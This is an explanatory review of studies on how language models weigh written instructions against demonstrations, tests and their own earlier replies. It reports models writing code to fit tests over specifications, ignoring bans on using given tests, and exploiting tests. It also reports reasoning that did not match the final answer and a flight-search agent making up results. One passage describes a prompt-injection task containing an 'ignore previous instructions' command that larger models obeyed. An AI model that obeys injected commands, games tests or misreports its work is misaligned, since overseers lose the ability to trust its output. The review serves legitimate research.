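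At first, the models followed instructions to choose either side. Within a small fraction of the first pass through the training data, they chose the trained side on nearly all new questions when the prompt did not mention a side. With more training, they also stopped following instructions to choose the opposite side. The same happened on topics absent from the training data and with three training methods, two of which use preferences between answers instead of a single correct answer.

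Dierking and colleagues also asked the models which of the two answers expressed the opposite view. The models failed this test on most questions where an instruction no longer worked, so the researchers attribute the loss mainly to a failure to recognize the opposite view and only to a small extent to refusal. Further training on recognition questions alone restored much of the models' ability to follow the instruction, while mostly preserving their preference for the trained side.

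The recognition test cannot fully separate the two explanations. It presents the same pair of answers, so a model that had learned to pick the trained side whatever the prompt asked would fail both tests, even if it still had the relevant knowledge. The models kept the ability to argue for the opposite side longer when they answered in their own words, and some could still do so after they had stopped choosing it in multiple-choice questions. This suggests part of the early loss was specific to the multiple-choice format. With further training, the written answers also became harder to steer.

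This training was deliberately one-sided, whereas ordinary instruction tuning covers many tasks and requests. The experiment shows that training can make a model less responsive to instructions, but it does not show how much this happens in commercial models.

### What size does for each

When an instruction states the unusual rule, larger Qwen models apply it more often. These models had already been instruction-tuned, so the evidence applies to the kind of model most people use. The exception on MultiArith and the large effect of reasoning suggest that some failures come from the difficulty of computing the unusual answer as well as from the strength of the habit.

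With demonstrations, a model also has to infer the unusual rule. The benefit of size is clearest in base models. Instruction tuning removed this benefit in the PaLM family, where even the 540-billion-parameter Flan-PaLM did not adopt the flipped labels. The difference between the two versions of Llama 3.1 is smaller, which suggests that the effect of instruction tuning varies with the training. There is no fixed size at which demonstrations begin to overcome habit. The 8-billion-parameter Llama base model, from 2024, mostly followed eight flipped demonstrations on film reviews. GPT-3 has more than 20 times as many parameters, but it reached only chance on average with 32 demonstrations.

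## Which wins when a written rule and a set of demonstrations disagree?

In mathematics, most models follow a written rule when demonstrations contradict it. But in programming, the most capable models write code that fits the tests instead of the written requirements. Ability explains some of this difference, because a model can't follow demonstrations unless it can work out the rule behind them.

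### One conflict in four trials

One of the 550 conflicts that Wang and colleagues built uses the functions 9*x* − 23 and 9*x* − 27. The query is *x* = −15, where the first function gives −158 and the second −162. The prompt states one function in words, for example as "multiply the number by nine and subtract twenty-three". It shows the other through ten pairs of inputs and outputs, which might include 2 → −9 and 5 → 18. The same conflict appears in four trials:

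| First in the prompt | Second in the prompt | Answer that follows the rule | Answer that follows the examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule for 9*x* − 23 | Examples of 9*x* − 27 | −158 | −162 |
| Examples of 9*x* − 27 | Rule for 9*x* − 23 | −158 | −162 |
| Rule for 9*x* − 27 | Examples of 9*x* − 23 | −162 | −158 |
| Examples of 9*x* − 23 | Rule for 9*x* − 27 | −162 | −158 |

A model that always used whatever came second, or one that always answered −158, would follow the rule in two of the four trials. An instruction-following rate far from 50% must therefore have some other cause.

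### Written rules usually win in mathematics

Wang and colleagues wrote each rule in three styles: plain language without symbols, formal notation, and a sentence containing formulas. They compared each style with examples and with the other two styles. The percentages below pool all the models and leave out answers that matched neither function.

| Comparison | Answers that followed the first of the two (%) |
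|---|---|
| Plain language or examples | 77.80 |
| Formal notation or examples | 93.04 |
| Sentence with formulas or examples | 93.27 |
| Formal notation or plain language | 87.45 |
| Sentence with formulas or plain language | 86.77 |
| Formal notation or sentence with formulas | 59.67 |

The 77.80% figure covers models that behaved very differently. When the rule was in plain language, GPT-5.4-nano followed the examples 55.64% of the time and GPT-5-nano 49.63%, while Llama-3.3-70B did so only 2.98% of the time. The other models ranged from 6% to 26%. When the rule was in formal notation, no model followed the examples more than 26% of the time.

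Order had little effect in five of the six comparisons, where models followed the second option between 51% and 55% of the time. When the choice was between formal notation and a sentence with formulas, they followed the second option 68% of the time. Position seems to matter most when the two options differ little in other ways.

The gap between more and less capable models was smaller outside the GPT family. When examples conflicted with plain-language instructions, the more capable models again followed the examples more often, and the gap reached 8 percentage points among the DeepSeek models and 11 among the Llama models.

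### Could the models have followed the examples?

Some of this apparent preference for written rules may come from models that couldn't infer the function from the examples. Wang and colleagues found that when plain language competed with examples, 6.36% of answers matched neither function, compared with 1.34% to 2.02% in the other comparisons. On inspection, the models had typically failed to infer the function from the examples, or had inferred it but misapplied it. The true number of failures is probably higher, because this figure excludes cases where a model couldn't infer the function and followed the written rule instead.

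The results also depended on the kind of function. For linear functions, derivatives and sequences in which each term is calculated from the last, models followed the examples over a plain-language rule in nearly half of the conflicts, and sometimes in more than half. They followed the examples much less often when the task was to count a point's connections in a network. The examples for that task give the number of connections at four other points, which usually isn't enough to determine the number at the point in the query, so only the written rule fully specifies the answer.

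Models followed the same examples about three times as often when the competing rule was in plain language as when it was in formal notation. Inability alone cannot explain this difference, so the form of the written rule must matter too, perhaps because a formula is easier to apply.

To remove the need for inference, Wang and colleagues ran a second experiment with 100 pairs of logical formulas, each with four true-or-false variables. The prompt gave one formula in symbols and the other as a complete table of its 16 possible inputs and their outputs. A model could find the table's answer by looking up one row, while the symbolic formula required some calculation. Models still followed the symbolic formula 87.96% of the time. This is the best evidence that they favour a compact rule over a list of cases even when they could easily use the list.

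In the word-redefinition experiment by Goworek and Dubossarsky, a single sentence that implied the reverse redefinition could also override an instruction. For example, after an instruction to read "mouse" as "letter", a sentence such as "The letter eats crumbs" reversed the model's preference between the two words. The preference shifted toward the word in the sentence, so repetition may have contributed. The sentence always came after the instruction, so the experiment does not separate the effect of the example from the effect of its position.

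### Rules about medicines

Wang and colleagues also took age limits and kidney-function thresholds from US drug labels and paired each genuine rule with an altered one, for a total of 166 conflicts. All nine models they tested followed the examples less often than the written rules, between 0.4% and 38.5% of the time depending on the model and the style of the rule.

This apparent strong preference for written rules may instead arise because the examples don't settle the answer, as in the one conflict printed in full. The genuine rule allows a drug from the age of 12, and the altered rule from 17. The three examples of the genuine rule show that the drug is allowed at 16 and 22 but not at 8. The question is about a patient of 14. The examples fit any minimum age from 9 to 16, so even a careful reader who trusted them completely would have to guess whether this patient may take the drug.

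Every model also favored the stricter rule, choosing it 52% to 87% of the time, whether or not it was the genuine one. In 31 real disagreements between US and European regulators, the models chose the stricter rule 55% to 68% of the time.

### Written requirements and tests

Programmers often describe what a function should do and also write unit tests, which check its outputs on particular inputs. A unit test resembles a demonstration because it pairs an input with the correct output.

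Wang and colleagues made 67 conflicts of this kind from a collection of short Python tasks. Each conflict used two versions of a task that differed in one detail, such as whether a threshold is inclusive or whether counting starts at zero or one. The prompt contained a written description of one version and three tests for the other, with no indication of which had priority. As in the mathematical experiment, each conflict appeared in four trials. The researchers then ran the model's program on hidden tests to see which version it followed.

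For each model, the table shows the share of programs that followed the tests, counting only programs that clearly matched one version. The "reasoning effort" setting controls how much a model reasons before answering. A model at the default setting may still have reasoned.

| Model | Reasoning effort | Followed the tests (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | High | 97.1 |
| Kimi-K3 | Maximum | 94.0 |
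| GPT-5-nano | Default | 85.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Default | 78.4 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | High | 74.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | High | 69.3 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | High | 67.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Default | 57.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Default | 34.7 |
| Llama-4-Scout | Default | 28.2 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | Default | 17.4 |
| Gemma-3-4B | Default | 16.5 |

Wang and colleagues report that stronger models generally favoured the tests, though this preference didn't rise steadily with capability. Their experiment can't separate the effect of general capability from that of reasoning, because the four models that mostly followed the description are also older and have no reasoning mode.

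Several models followed tests far more often than they had followed mathematical examples. Llama-3.3-70B rose from 3% to 35%, and GPT-5-nano from 50% to 86%. One likely reason is that the tests' version was easy to infer, because the description gave all but one detail and a single test that contradicted it could reveal that detail. Models may also give tests more weight because programmers use them to decide whether code is correct and developers often use them to score a model's code during training. The experiment does not show how much each reason contributed.

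Between 1% and 6% of each model's programs passed the three visible tests but failed the hidden tests for both versions. These programs followed neither general rule, and the table leaves them out.

Tests are a weaker guide when no description accompanies them to convey the rule. Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Code Language Models Follow Tests?*, gave five models pairs of tasks in which only the visible tests showed which of two rules the program should implement. A model succeeded on a pair if it wrote a correct program for each rule, as judged on new inputs. Average success rates ranged from 11.1% to 65.8% across the models. Two of the models implemented both rules every time when the prompt described them in words, so they could write the programs, and their failures came from not inferring the rule from the tests.

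### Tests that the model must not use

An instruction can also conflict with examples by forbidding the model to use them. In *Artificial or Just Artful?*, Ben Sghaier, Delcourt and Sahraoui (2025) gave five models 148 difficult programming tasks. Some prompts contained only the task. Others also included all the tests used for scoring, with or without an instruction not to use them to write the code. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved on the first attempt.

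| Model | No tests | Tests shown | Tests shown but forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 24.3 | 50.7 | 50.0 |
| Phi-4 | 23.6 | 54.7 | 56.8 |
| OpenCoder-8B | 17.6 | 37.8 | 38.5 |
| Ministral-8B | 15.5 | 37.2 | 37.8 |
| GPT-5-nano | 24.4 | 49.2 | 52.4 |

Including the tests in the prompt roughly doubled the success rate, and forbidding their use barely changed that rate. When the prompt contained only about half of the tests, the gains were smaller, but the ban again made little difference.

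Some models did respond to the ban in other ways. When Ministral was free to use the tests, its programs differed by about 41 lines on average from the ones it wrote without tests. When it was told not to use them, the difference fell to 18 lines. Phi-4 changed similarly, but GPT-5-nano showed no significant change. Ben Sghaier and colleagues conclude that models routinely override such prohibitions.

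It is unclear what fully obeying the ban would look like, since even a person who had read the tests would find it hard to write code as if they had not. The tests agreed with the task and probably filled in details that the short descriptions left out. They also stayed in the prompt, where they could affect every token the model produced. The experiment shows that banning the use of information is a poor way to keep it from influencing an answer, and that leaving it out of the prompt is much more reliable. It is weaker evidence about whether models would follow tests that contradict the task.

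### Larger models that got worse

Earlier evidence on these conflicts came from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest for tasks on which larger models did worse than smaller ones. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the winning entries. In one of them, Pattern Match Suppression, the model is told to break a pattern. For example, the prompt might request six symbols that alternate between A and B but end "unexpectedly", and then supply the first five: A, B, A, B, A. The correct continuation is another A, because B would complete the pattern. People answered every item in a sample correctly. Among the larger models, only GPT-4 and versions of GPT-3 with further training on highly rated outputs ever got it right. The smallest models in most families did slightly better than the larger ones, perhaps because they were worse at recognizing the pattern. The symbols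 are not full demonstrations, since they don't pair inputs with outputs, and McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that "unexpectedly" is vague.

Another winning task, Prompt Injection, had the opposite problem. The prompt told the model to capitalize or repeat sentences and not to follow any instructions in them, then gave several demonstrations. The last sentence was itself a command, such as one to ignore previous instructions and list the Seven Dwarves. The smallest models could not do the task, and somewhat larger ones learned to copy the sentence. The largest began to obey the command, despite both the earlier instruction and the demonstrations that supported it. Models trained to follow instructions were among the worst performers.

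In Hindsight Neglect, the demonstrations were correct but misleading. In each one, a person's decision to take a bet was labeled right or wrong. In all ten, good bets won and bad bets lost, so the labels fitted both the odds and the outcome. The final question described a bad bet that won. For example, a bet with a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of winning $5 has an expected value of −$46.70, so the right answer is no even if the person wins. Larger models answered yes more often, as the outcome would suggest.

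*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) reports that these trends reversed on six of the 11 tasks, with performance rising again in still larger models. Adding one demonstration of the correct behaviour to the prompt stopped the steady decline on every task. GPT-4 answered every Hindsight Neglect question correctly.

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) describes a later test of Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and o4-mini on nine of the tasks, which did not include Prompt Injection. Most of these models were almost perfect on Hindsight Neglect, however long they reasoned, and Claude Sonnet 4 got better at Pattern Match Suppression with more reasoning. The early failures therefore mostly disappeared in later models, at least for conflicts that a reader can resolve by thinking about the question.

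### Which guide should a reader follow?

People sometimes follow an example over a written rule. LeFevre and Dixon (1986) ran six experiments in which participants received written instructions for reasoning problems and an example that contradicted the instructions. Most participants consistently followed the example, according to Reed and Bolstad's *Use of Examples and Procedures in Problem Solving* (1991).

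Reed and Bolstad's own experiment suggests a reason. They asked 65 algebra students to write equations for problems about two people sharing a job. Students with a written procedure got 15% of the equations right, those with a worked example 34%, and those with both 42%. The example helped most when a new problem had the same structure. Reed and Bolstad estimated that students had a 96% chance of getting one value in an equation right by copying the example's structure and a 65% chance by following a written step. Each equation has five values, so the chance of getting a whole equation right would be about 82% (0.96⁵) with a matching example and 12% (0.65⁵) with a written procedure. The students' scores on individual values were lower than the estimates, but the order was the same.

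Examples were easier than written rules for these students to use, but the reverse seems to be true for many language models in mathematics. Both may rely on the guide they can use more successfully, which is sensible for avoiding mistakes in carrying out the task but less so if the guide itself is wrong.

A reader who can use both has to judge which is more likely to contain the mistake. Suppose that a writer gets the instruction wrong with probability *e*, and each of *k* demonstrations wrong with the same probability, independently of the others. If the instruction disagrees with all *k* demonstrations, the odds that the instruction is the one at fault are

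((1 − *e*) / *e*)^(*k* − 1) to 1

If a written rule and the demonstrations disagree and each has a one in 50 chance of being wrong, the odds that the mistake is in the rule are even with one demonstration and 49 to 1 with two. By this reasoning, a reader who sees ten pairs that fit 9*x* − 27 exactly and an instruction to subtract 23 should usually trust the pairs, because one slip in the instruction is far more likely than ten matching slips in the pairs. Most of the models that Wang and colleagues tested did not do this.

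Errors in demonstrations are often not independent. If someone generated ten input-output pairs with an outdated version of a program, all ten reflect the same mistake, so they are barely stronger evidence than one pair. In such cases, the number of demonstrations matters less than where they came from, but prompts rarely include that information.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) discusses a programming task that shows how a description can expose a faulty test. The description asks for a series of dates that includes both the first and the last day, so January 1 to January 10 should give ten dates. The test subtracts one date from the other and expects nine, which looks like a counting error. Two models wrote programs that returned ten dates, and a third model, acting as judge, accepted the programs, but they failed the test. The researchers then reworded the description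 to match the test, which made the benchmark consistent but turned what was probably a mistake into a requirement.

Wang and colleagues argue that neither tests nor descriptions should always have priority. Tests are precise, but they can be incomplete, outdated or wrong. A working reference program can sometimes settle the disagreement, and *TestSuiteBench* (2026) includes rules for using one to decide why a test has failed. The person or model judging the failure must run the program on the input in question. To blame the written specification for contradicting the program, they must quote the misleading sentence word for word. If the specification does not cover the behaviour, they must record a gap in the specification, not an error in the test.

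When there is no third source, the best response may be to report the conflict. Wang and colleagues repeated the mathematical experiment with two models and allowed them to answer "uncertain". DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so in 6% of trials and GPT-5-nano in 17%. GPT-5-nano answered "uncertain" in 64% of conflicts between formal notation and a sentence with formulas, but in only 1.6% of conflicts between a plain-language rule and examples. In the original experiment, it had followed the plain-language rule and the examples about equally often. A model that splits evenly between a rule and examples therefore won't necessarily report that they disagree. It may not have detected the conflict, which requires checking the rule against at least one example.

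A user can also state in advance whether the written rule or the demonstrations take priority. One of the prompts in *ImpossibleBench* (2025), a benchmark that measures how readily models exploit test cases, tells the model to implement the written specification and, if a test contradicts it, to stop and explain the problem. This prompt is not entirely consistent, because it also describes the tests as ones that "your implementation must pass".

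## How long does an instruction hold when the conversation shows it being ignored?

A model's own earlier replies stay in the prompt, so in a long conversation they work much like demonstrations. If those replies break an instruction the user gave at the start, most models soon break it too. When the instruction calls for a short fixed phrase, one to three contrary replies are often enough to make a model drop it. Instructions to do a task, such as translating every question, usually last longer, but models differ enormously in how long they follow them.

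### Scripted replies that break the instruction

Camassa and Shiller measured this. Each conversation opens with a user message that gives an instruction for the whole conversation, such as to answer every question with "USA", and asks a first factual question. The experimenters wrote the model's next 1 to 50 replies themselves, and every one breaks the instruction in the same way, in this case by answering "EU". The user then asks a new question, and the model answers freely. Answering "USA" counts as following the instruction, and "EU" as following the pattern. Only an exact match counts, so a model that apologized for the earlier replies before answering "USA" would get no credit.

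The experiment covered 13 instruction-tuned models at 12 conversation lengths, with 35 sets of questions for each length. Five instructions asked for a fixed phrase. One was "USA", and the other four were two opposing pairs, "I love being helpful" and "I hate being helpful", and "The earth is round" and "The earth is flat". For each of these four, the scripted replies gave the opposite phrase. The other eight instructions asked the model to translate each question into Russian or French, answer in JavaScript or Python, write in a casual or formal style, or mention that it likes or dislikes being helpful. For these, the scripted replies did the alternative, such as translating into French when the user had asked for Russian.

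The table gives each model's instruction-following rate, averaged over all 12 lengths, and the smallest number of scripted replies at which the rate was 50% or less.

| Model | Fixed phrases, average (%) | Replies until 50% or less | Tasks, average (%) | Replies until 50% or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99 | never | 70 | 22 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89 | 50 | 57 | 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49 | 16 | 67 | 22 |
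| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41 | 8 | 62 | 16 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26 | 3 | 32 | 4 |
| Kimi K2 | 13 | 2 | 54 | 11 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 11 | 2 | 22 | 3 |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 10 | 1 | 57 | 43 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 8 | 2 | 38 | 6 |
| Qwen3 30B | 4 | 2 | 42 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 | 1 | 19 | 2 |
| Hermes-4 70B | 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1 | 1 | 32 | 6 |
| All models | 27 | 7 | 43 | 12 |

The averages depend on which lengths the experimenters chose. Half of the lengths are eight replies or fewer, so a model that always obeyed at those lengths and never at longer ones would average 50%. A model that obeyed after one contrary reply but never after two would average about 8%. The overall figures of 27% and 43% are useful for comparing models and instructions, but they don't measure how likely a model is to keep following an instruction in a typical conversation.

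Camassa and Shiller call the shift from instruction to pattern "universal". Llama 3.3 70B is a clear exception on fixed phrases, where it still followed the instruction 95% of the time after 50 contrary replies. It did shift to the pattern on tasks, so "universal" is accurate only if shifting on one of the two kinds of instruction is enough to count. Llama 3.1 70B followed the instruction 49% of the time in the same fixed-phrase test. Meta's training, the format in which the model receives a conversation, or the training data might explain the Llama results, but the experiment doesn't test any of these. Llama 3.3 also followed the written rule almost every time in the mathematical conflicts that Wang and colleagues tested, which suggests that it gives unusual weight to explicit instructions.

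The figure for GPT-5.2 on fixed phrases is uncertain. The paper's main table gives 10%, but a second table, which compares the model with its reasoning version, gives 17% for what appears to be the same condition. The paper does not explain the difference. Both figures are far below the model's 57% on tasks.

Larger models were not reliably more robust. The 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 did worse than the 30-billion one on both kinds of instruction, and Gemma 3 27B did worse than the 12B version on fixed phrases. Camassa and Shiller also compared the rates with scores on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, and IFBench, a test of following precise instructions. Neither score predicted how well a model held to a fixed phrase. For tasks, the correlation was 0.55 with IFBench, just short of statistical significance, and 0.35 with GPQA. With only 13 models, the study could easily miss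 a moderate relationship.

### Why tasks hold up better

All the models except the two Llamas followed instructions to do a task more often than instructions to repeat a phrase. This may be because a model has to read a question to translate it but can answer "USA" without reading it. Another possible reason is that translations vary from one question to the next, so the scripted replies form a less obvious pattern.

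Camassa and Shiller tried to separate these explanations by testing three more instructions on three of the models. The first was to classify each question in one word as science or humanities, while the scripted replies were always "economics". Following this instruction requires reading the question, but the scripted replies are short and identical. The other two were to ignore the question and write one to three sentences about either animals or geography, while the scripted replies described the other topic. Following these doesn't require reading the question, but the scripted replies vary. The table shows average instruction-following rates in percent.

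| Instruction | Gemma 3 27B | GPT-5.2 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer "USA" | 8 | 10 | 99 |
| Classify the question | 20 | 17 | 93 |
| Write about geography | 42 | 79 | 51 |
| Write about animals | 40 | 94 | 73 |
| Average of the eight tasks | 38 | 57 | 70 |

Having to read the question helped Gemma and GPT-5.2 only a little, while writing varied sentences helped a great deal. Camassa and Shiller conclude that variety in the output is the main source of robustness. They suspect that a short reply repeated word for word strongly engages the parts of a model that copy earlier text.

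The evidence supports the first half of this argument better than the second. Engagement with the question is clearly not enough, but the experiment can't separate the effect of variety from that of length. The sentences about animals and geography were longer and more natural than a single word, as well as more varied, and no instruction called for short, varied replies or for the same long passage every time. Llama 3.3 also showed the opposite pattern, falling from 99% with a fixed phrase to 51% and 73% with varied sentences.

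### Instructions that fit or oppose a model's training

The content of an instruction made an especially large difference to Claude Opus 4.6. The model obeyed 87% of the time when told to say that the earth is round or that it loved being helpful, but only 6% of the time when told to say that the earth is flat or that it hated being helpful. Its overall rate on fixed phrases was 49%, far from the rate in either case. The scripted replies oppose the instruction in both cases, but the model's habit supports the instruction in the first and opposes it in the second.

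Across all 13 models, the gap was 14 percentage points for the phrases about helpfulness (32% against 18%) and 10 points for those about the earth (33% against 23%). The combined gap was 28 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 22 for GPT-5.2, but 4 or less for eight models. Most of those eight had little room for a gap because they hardly ever held to any fixed phrase or, in Llama 3.3's case, almost always did.

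The effect was less consistent on tasks. When models were told to express either a liking or a dislike of being helpful within a longer answer, Claude Opus 4.6 followed the two instructions at rates only 1 point apart. GPT-5.2 followed the "like" instruction 48 points more often, while Kimi K2 followed the "dislike" instruction 51 points more often. Trained values can affect how long an instruction lasts, but these results come from just three pairs of instructions and don't show that models in general keep following instructions longer when they match their trained values.

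Contrary examples can also weaken values that developers want a model to keep. Earlier research found that many examples of harmful compliance can undermine a model's safety training.

### What reasoning changes

In the two models that Camassa and Shiller tested both with and without reasoning, instructions lasted much longer when the model reasoned before answering. With reasoning, GPT-5.2's average rate of following the instruction rose from 57% to 92% on tasks and from 17% to 64% on fixed phrases. Hermes-4 70B's rose from 4% to 60% on tasks and from 2% to 68% on fixed phrases. Even with reasoning, Hermes-4's rate fell to 50% or less after 22 scripted replies on tasks and 31 on fixed phrases.

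The paper prints some of Hermes-4's reasoning, which shows two different ways to fail. In one conversation, the user had asked for every question to be translated into Russian, but 43 scripted replies had translated them into French. The model identified the contradiction, wavered several times, and concluded that the user had probably meant French and that the instruction was a mistake. It then answered in French.

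This conclusion is wrong but not absurd, since many consistent examples can be a reason to doubt an instruction, and the user had kept asking questions without complaint. But the reasoning at one point called the French translations the user's examples, although they appeared in the conversation as the model's own replies. A model repeating its own error 43 times is poor evidence of what the user wants.

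In the other conversation, the instruction was to answer "USA", but eight scripted replies had said "EU". The model's reasoning described these replies as a mistake and ended with the statement that the response should be "USA". The model then answered "EU", so anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have expected the right answer. Camassa and Shiller chose these conversations as illustrations and do not report how common each failure is.

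### Which stage of training helps?

The Allen Institute for AI released a version of OLMo 3.1 32B from each stage of training, so the stages can be compared. The first stage is ordinary instruction tuning. The second, direct preference optimization, makes the preferred response in each pair more likely. The third is reinforcement learning, with rewards for answers that a program can verify.

The preference stage made the model more likely to keep following the instruction, mainly when few scripted replies had ignored it. After one such reply, the rate of following the instruction rose from 43% to 85% on fixed phrases and from 30% to 94% on tasks. Averaged over all conversation lengths, the gains were much smaller, from 4% to 11% and from 4% to 22%. On fixed phrases, all three versions had dropped to zero by 16 replies.

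Reinforcement learning left both averages unchanged. It came after the preference stage, so the comparison doesn't show what it would have done on its own. The result is also weak evidence about reinforcement learning in general, because it comes from one model and other developers may reward different things, including obedience to an instruction over a long conversation.

### Can models predict that they will give way?

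In a separate test on the fixed phrases, Camassa and Shiller asked each model, just before the last question, whether it would follow the instruction or the pattern. The predictions were correct 83.5% of the time, but always predicting the pattern would have been correct about 73% of the time, because the models followed the instruction in only 27% of these trials.

The models followed the instruction more often than they predicted. Llama 3.3 predicted that it would follow the instruction in 14% of trials and followed it in 93%. Asking for a prediction also changed how often some models then followed the instruction. GPT-5.2's rate rose from 10% to 33%, perhaps because the question mentioned the instruction again, but Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell from 41% to 14%.

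### Distance or contradiction?

The instruction always comes first in these conversations, so each extra scripted reply adds contrary evidence and also moves the instruction further from the final question. A model might become less likely to follow an instruction simply because it is far back in the prompt. The experiment did not include equally long conversations with neutral replies, which would have helped to rule this out.

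Other studies suggest that distance alone weakens an instruction much less, at least in short conversations. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) describes a test in which a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model had to answer only in French while the user wrote in English for eight turns. It replied in French 90% of the time at first and 81% to 87% of the time afterwards. In Camassa and Shiller's test, six contrary replies were enough to bring seven of the 13 models to 50% or less on tasks. The comparison is imperfect because the Qwen model's own French replies supported the instruction as the conversation went on.

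The word-redefinition experiment by Goworek and Dubossarsky keeps the distance between the instruction and the question roughly constant. A sentence placed between them that contradicted the instruction overrode it, while a sentence in the same place that used the word as instructed changed almost nothing. So in this case the contradiction explains the effect, rather than the extra text.

*IHEval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) varied both the contradiction and the position of the instruction. Six models from 2024 received a formatting instruction in the system message, which comes before the conversation and usually contains the developer's instructions. When an earlier exchange between user and model agreed with the instruction, the models followed it in their next reply 79.6% of the time. An earlier reply that contradicted the instruction lowered this to 68.9%, and a contradictory request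 from the user in that exchange lowered it further, to 59.5%. When the user's latest message also asked for a different format, the rate fell to 17.7%.

When the instruction was instead in the latest message, after an exchange that had followed a different format, the models obeyed it 84.2% of the time, compared with 85.9% with no earlier conversation. One contrary exchange therefore reduced compliance only slightly when the instruction came last. It remains unknown whether models would still follow such an instruction after 50 contrary exchanges.

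Position also matters when two written instructions conflict. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, tested 14 open models on tasks such as naming data fields in a particular style, changing only where each instruction appeared. When both instructions were in the same message, 72% to 95% of the replies that followed one of the two followed the first. When they were in separate messages, that share was 23% to 63%.

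This result does not apply to every kind of conflict, since Wang and colleagues mostly found a slight advantage for whichever of two specifications came second. Still, the result suggests that an instruction in the first message of a long conversation is at a disadvantage, at least for some models. In Laddha and colleagues' tests, Qwen3 models followed the later of two messages 69% to 89% of the time, while OpenAI's gpt-oss models did so only slightly more than half the time. That fits the poor results of the two larger Qwen3 models on fixed phrases, though the scripted replies themselves must explain some of their failure.

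### Would a system message protect the instruction?

Camassa and Shiller put their instructions in a user message. Developers usually put lasting instructions in the system message and intend them to take priority, but models have not reliably given them priority. In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) tested six older models with contradictory constraints in the system and user messages, such as at least ten sentences in one and fewer than five in the other. The models obeyed only the system message in 10% to 46% of cases, although they followed a constraint given on its own at least 75% of the time.

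The system message in that test also came first, so its position might have caused part of the failure. Laddha and colleagues separated the effects of position and message role in newer models. When later messages conflicted with an instruction at the start of the system message, the Qwen models followed the instruction only 6% to 42% of the time. The two gpt-oss models, which OpenAI trained to give system messages higher priority, followed it 63% and 76% of the time. In Qwen 3, moving the instruction to a system message at the end raised the rate by 20 to 48 percentage points, but the model still followed it in most conflicts in only three of the ten combinations of model size and reasoning setting.

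In this test, reasoning made models follow the earlier instruction, the system message, more often at four of the five Qwen 3 sizes and less often at five of the seven Qwen 3.5 sizes. Most of the Qwen 3.5 declines were not consistent across both halves of the scenarios. Reasoning helped more reliably when the prompt stated which instruction had priority. With numbered priorities, the largest Qwen 3.5 model followed the higher-ranked instruction 76% of the time without reasoning and 95% with it. Camassa and Shiller's reasoning models did better but still failed at times, perhaps because their prompts don't state whether the instruction outranks the replies.

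### Whose examples are they?

A user who writes worked examples presumably wants the model to imitate them. A scripted reply appears under the model's own name, so it shows what the model did rather than what the user wants, and by that reasoning it should count for less than a worked example. But the user's silence can look like approval, and training on conversations may teach a model to stay consistent with its earlier replies. Camassa and Shiller did not present the same replies as examples from the user, so their results don't show which of these effects is stronger.

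In one version of the test, the opening message explained that the user would write some of the assistant's answers and that the model should follow the instruction once the user stopped doing so. This version used only the "USA" instruction, six models and 15 trials at each length.

| Model | Without explanation (%) | With explanation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 14 | 54 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 8 | 35 |
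| GPT-5.2 | 73 | 90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37 | 46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7 | 11 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100 | 52 |

The explanation helped five of the six models, including the two Gemma models, which it helped a lot. This suggests they had been treating the scripted replies partly as evidence of how they should behave. The starting rate for GPT-5.2 is far above the 10% in the main test, probably because the two tests used different reasoning settings.

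Camassa and Shiller attribute the drop in Llama 3.3 to noise from the small sample, but a fall from 100% to 52% over several conversation lengths is much too large for that. The explanation in the opening message also mentions the competing answer, "EU", and a model that gives that message great weight might respond to the mention. Whatever the cause, the average gain over all six models was only 8 points and not statistically significant.

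### Ordinary conversations and newer models

No one appears to have repeated the main experiment on models released since May 2026. Later studies examine how a model's own replies influence it in other ways, and they find that this influence persists but is often weaker than the scripted conversations suggest.

In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, in conversations that revealed a task piece by piece. They then replayed the user's messages with every earlier model reply replaced by "Acknowledged", and let the model write a new final answer. Scores rose by an average of 2.7 points out of 100. In a smaller set of conversations, the gain was about 7 points whether or not the replacement text was as long as the original, so the shorter prompt did not cause it.

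The researchers also looked at 237 conversations in which the model had done worse than when it received the whole task at once. In 64% of these, replacing a single earlier reply improved the result. They tried about six replacements per conversation, so chance probably accounts for some of these improvements. Most replacements changed nothing. Unlike scripted replies, the replies in these conversations did not all make the same mistake, which may explain why their influence was smaller and less regular.

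Repetition is more common when a model works as an agent, taking many similar actions in a row. Wan, Cao and colleagues (*Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, 2026) found that agents imitate their own previous responses as if they were demonstrations, and that a longer history makes this worse. Tian, Wang and colleagues (*Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents*, 2026) tested 13 open models released up to September 2026 and found that one earlier action, even a correct one, could make a model more likely to ignore a restriction on a similar item. The effect differed greatly between models.

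*Fidelity Collapses with Table Size, Not Turn Count* (2026) describes a small pilot in which a single earlier reply led a flight-search agent in a working product to ignore an instruction. The reply presented a table of results without the search that produced it. In all five runs, when the user then asked to filter the results, the agent made up an answer instead of running the filter, despite a strongly worded instruction not to. When the earlier turn showed the agent using its search tool, all five runs were correct, even with a weaker instruction. The pilot covered one model and one flight route, so it is only suggestive.

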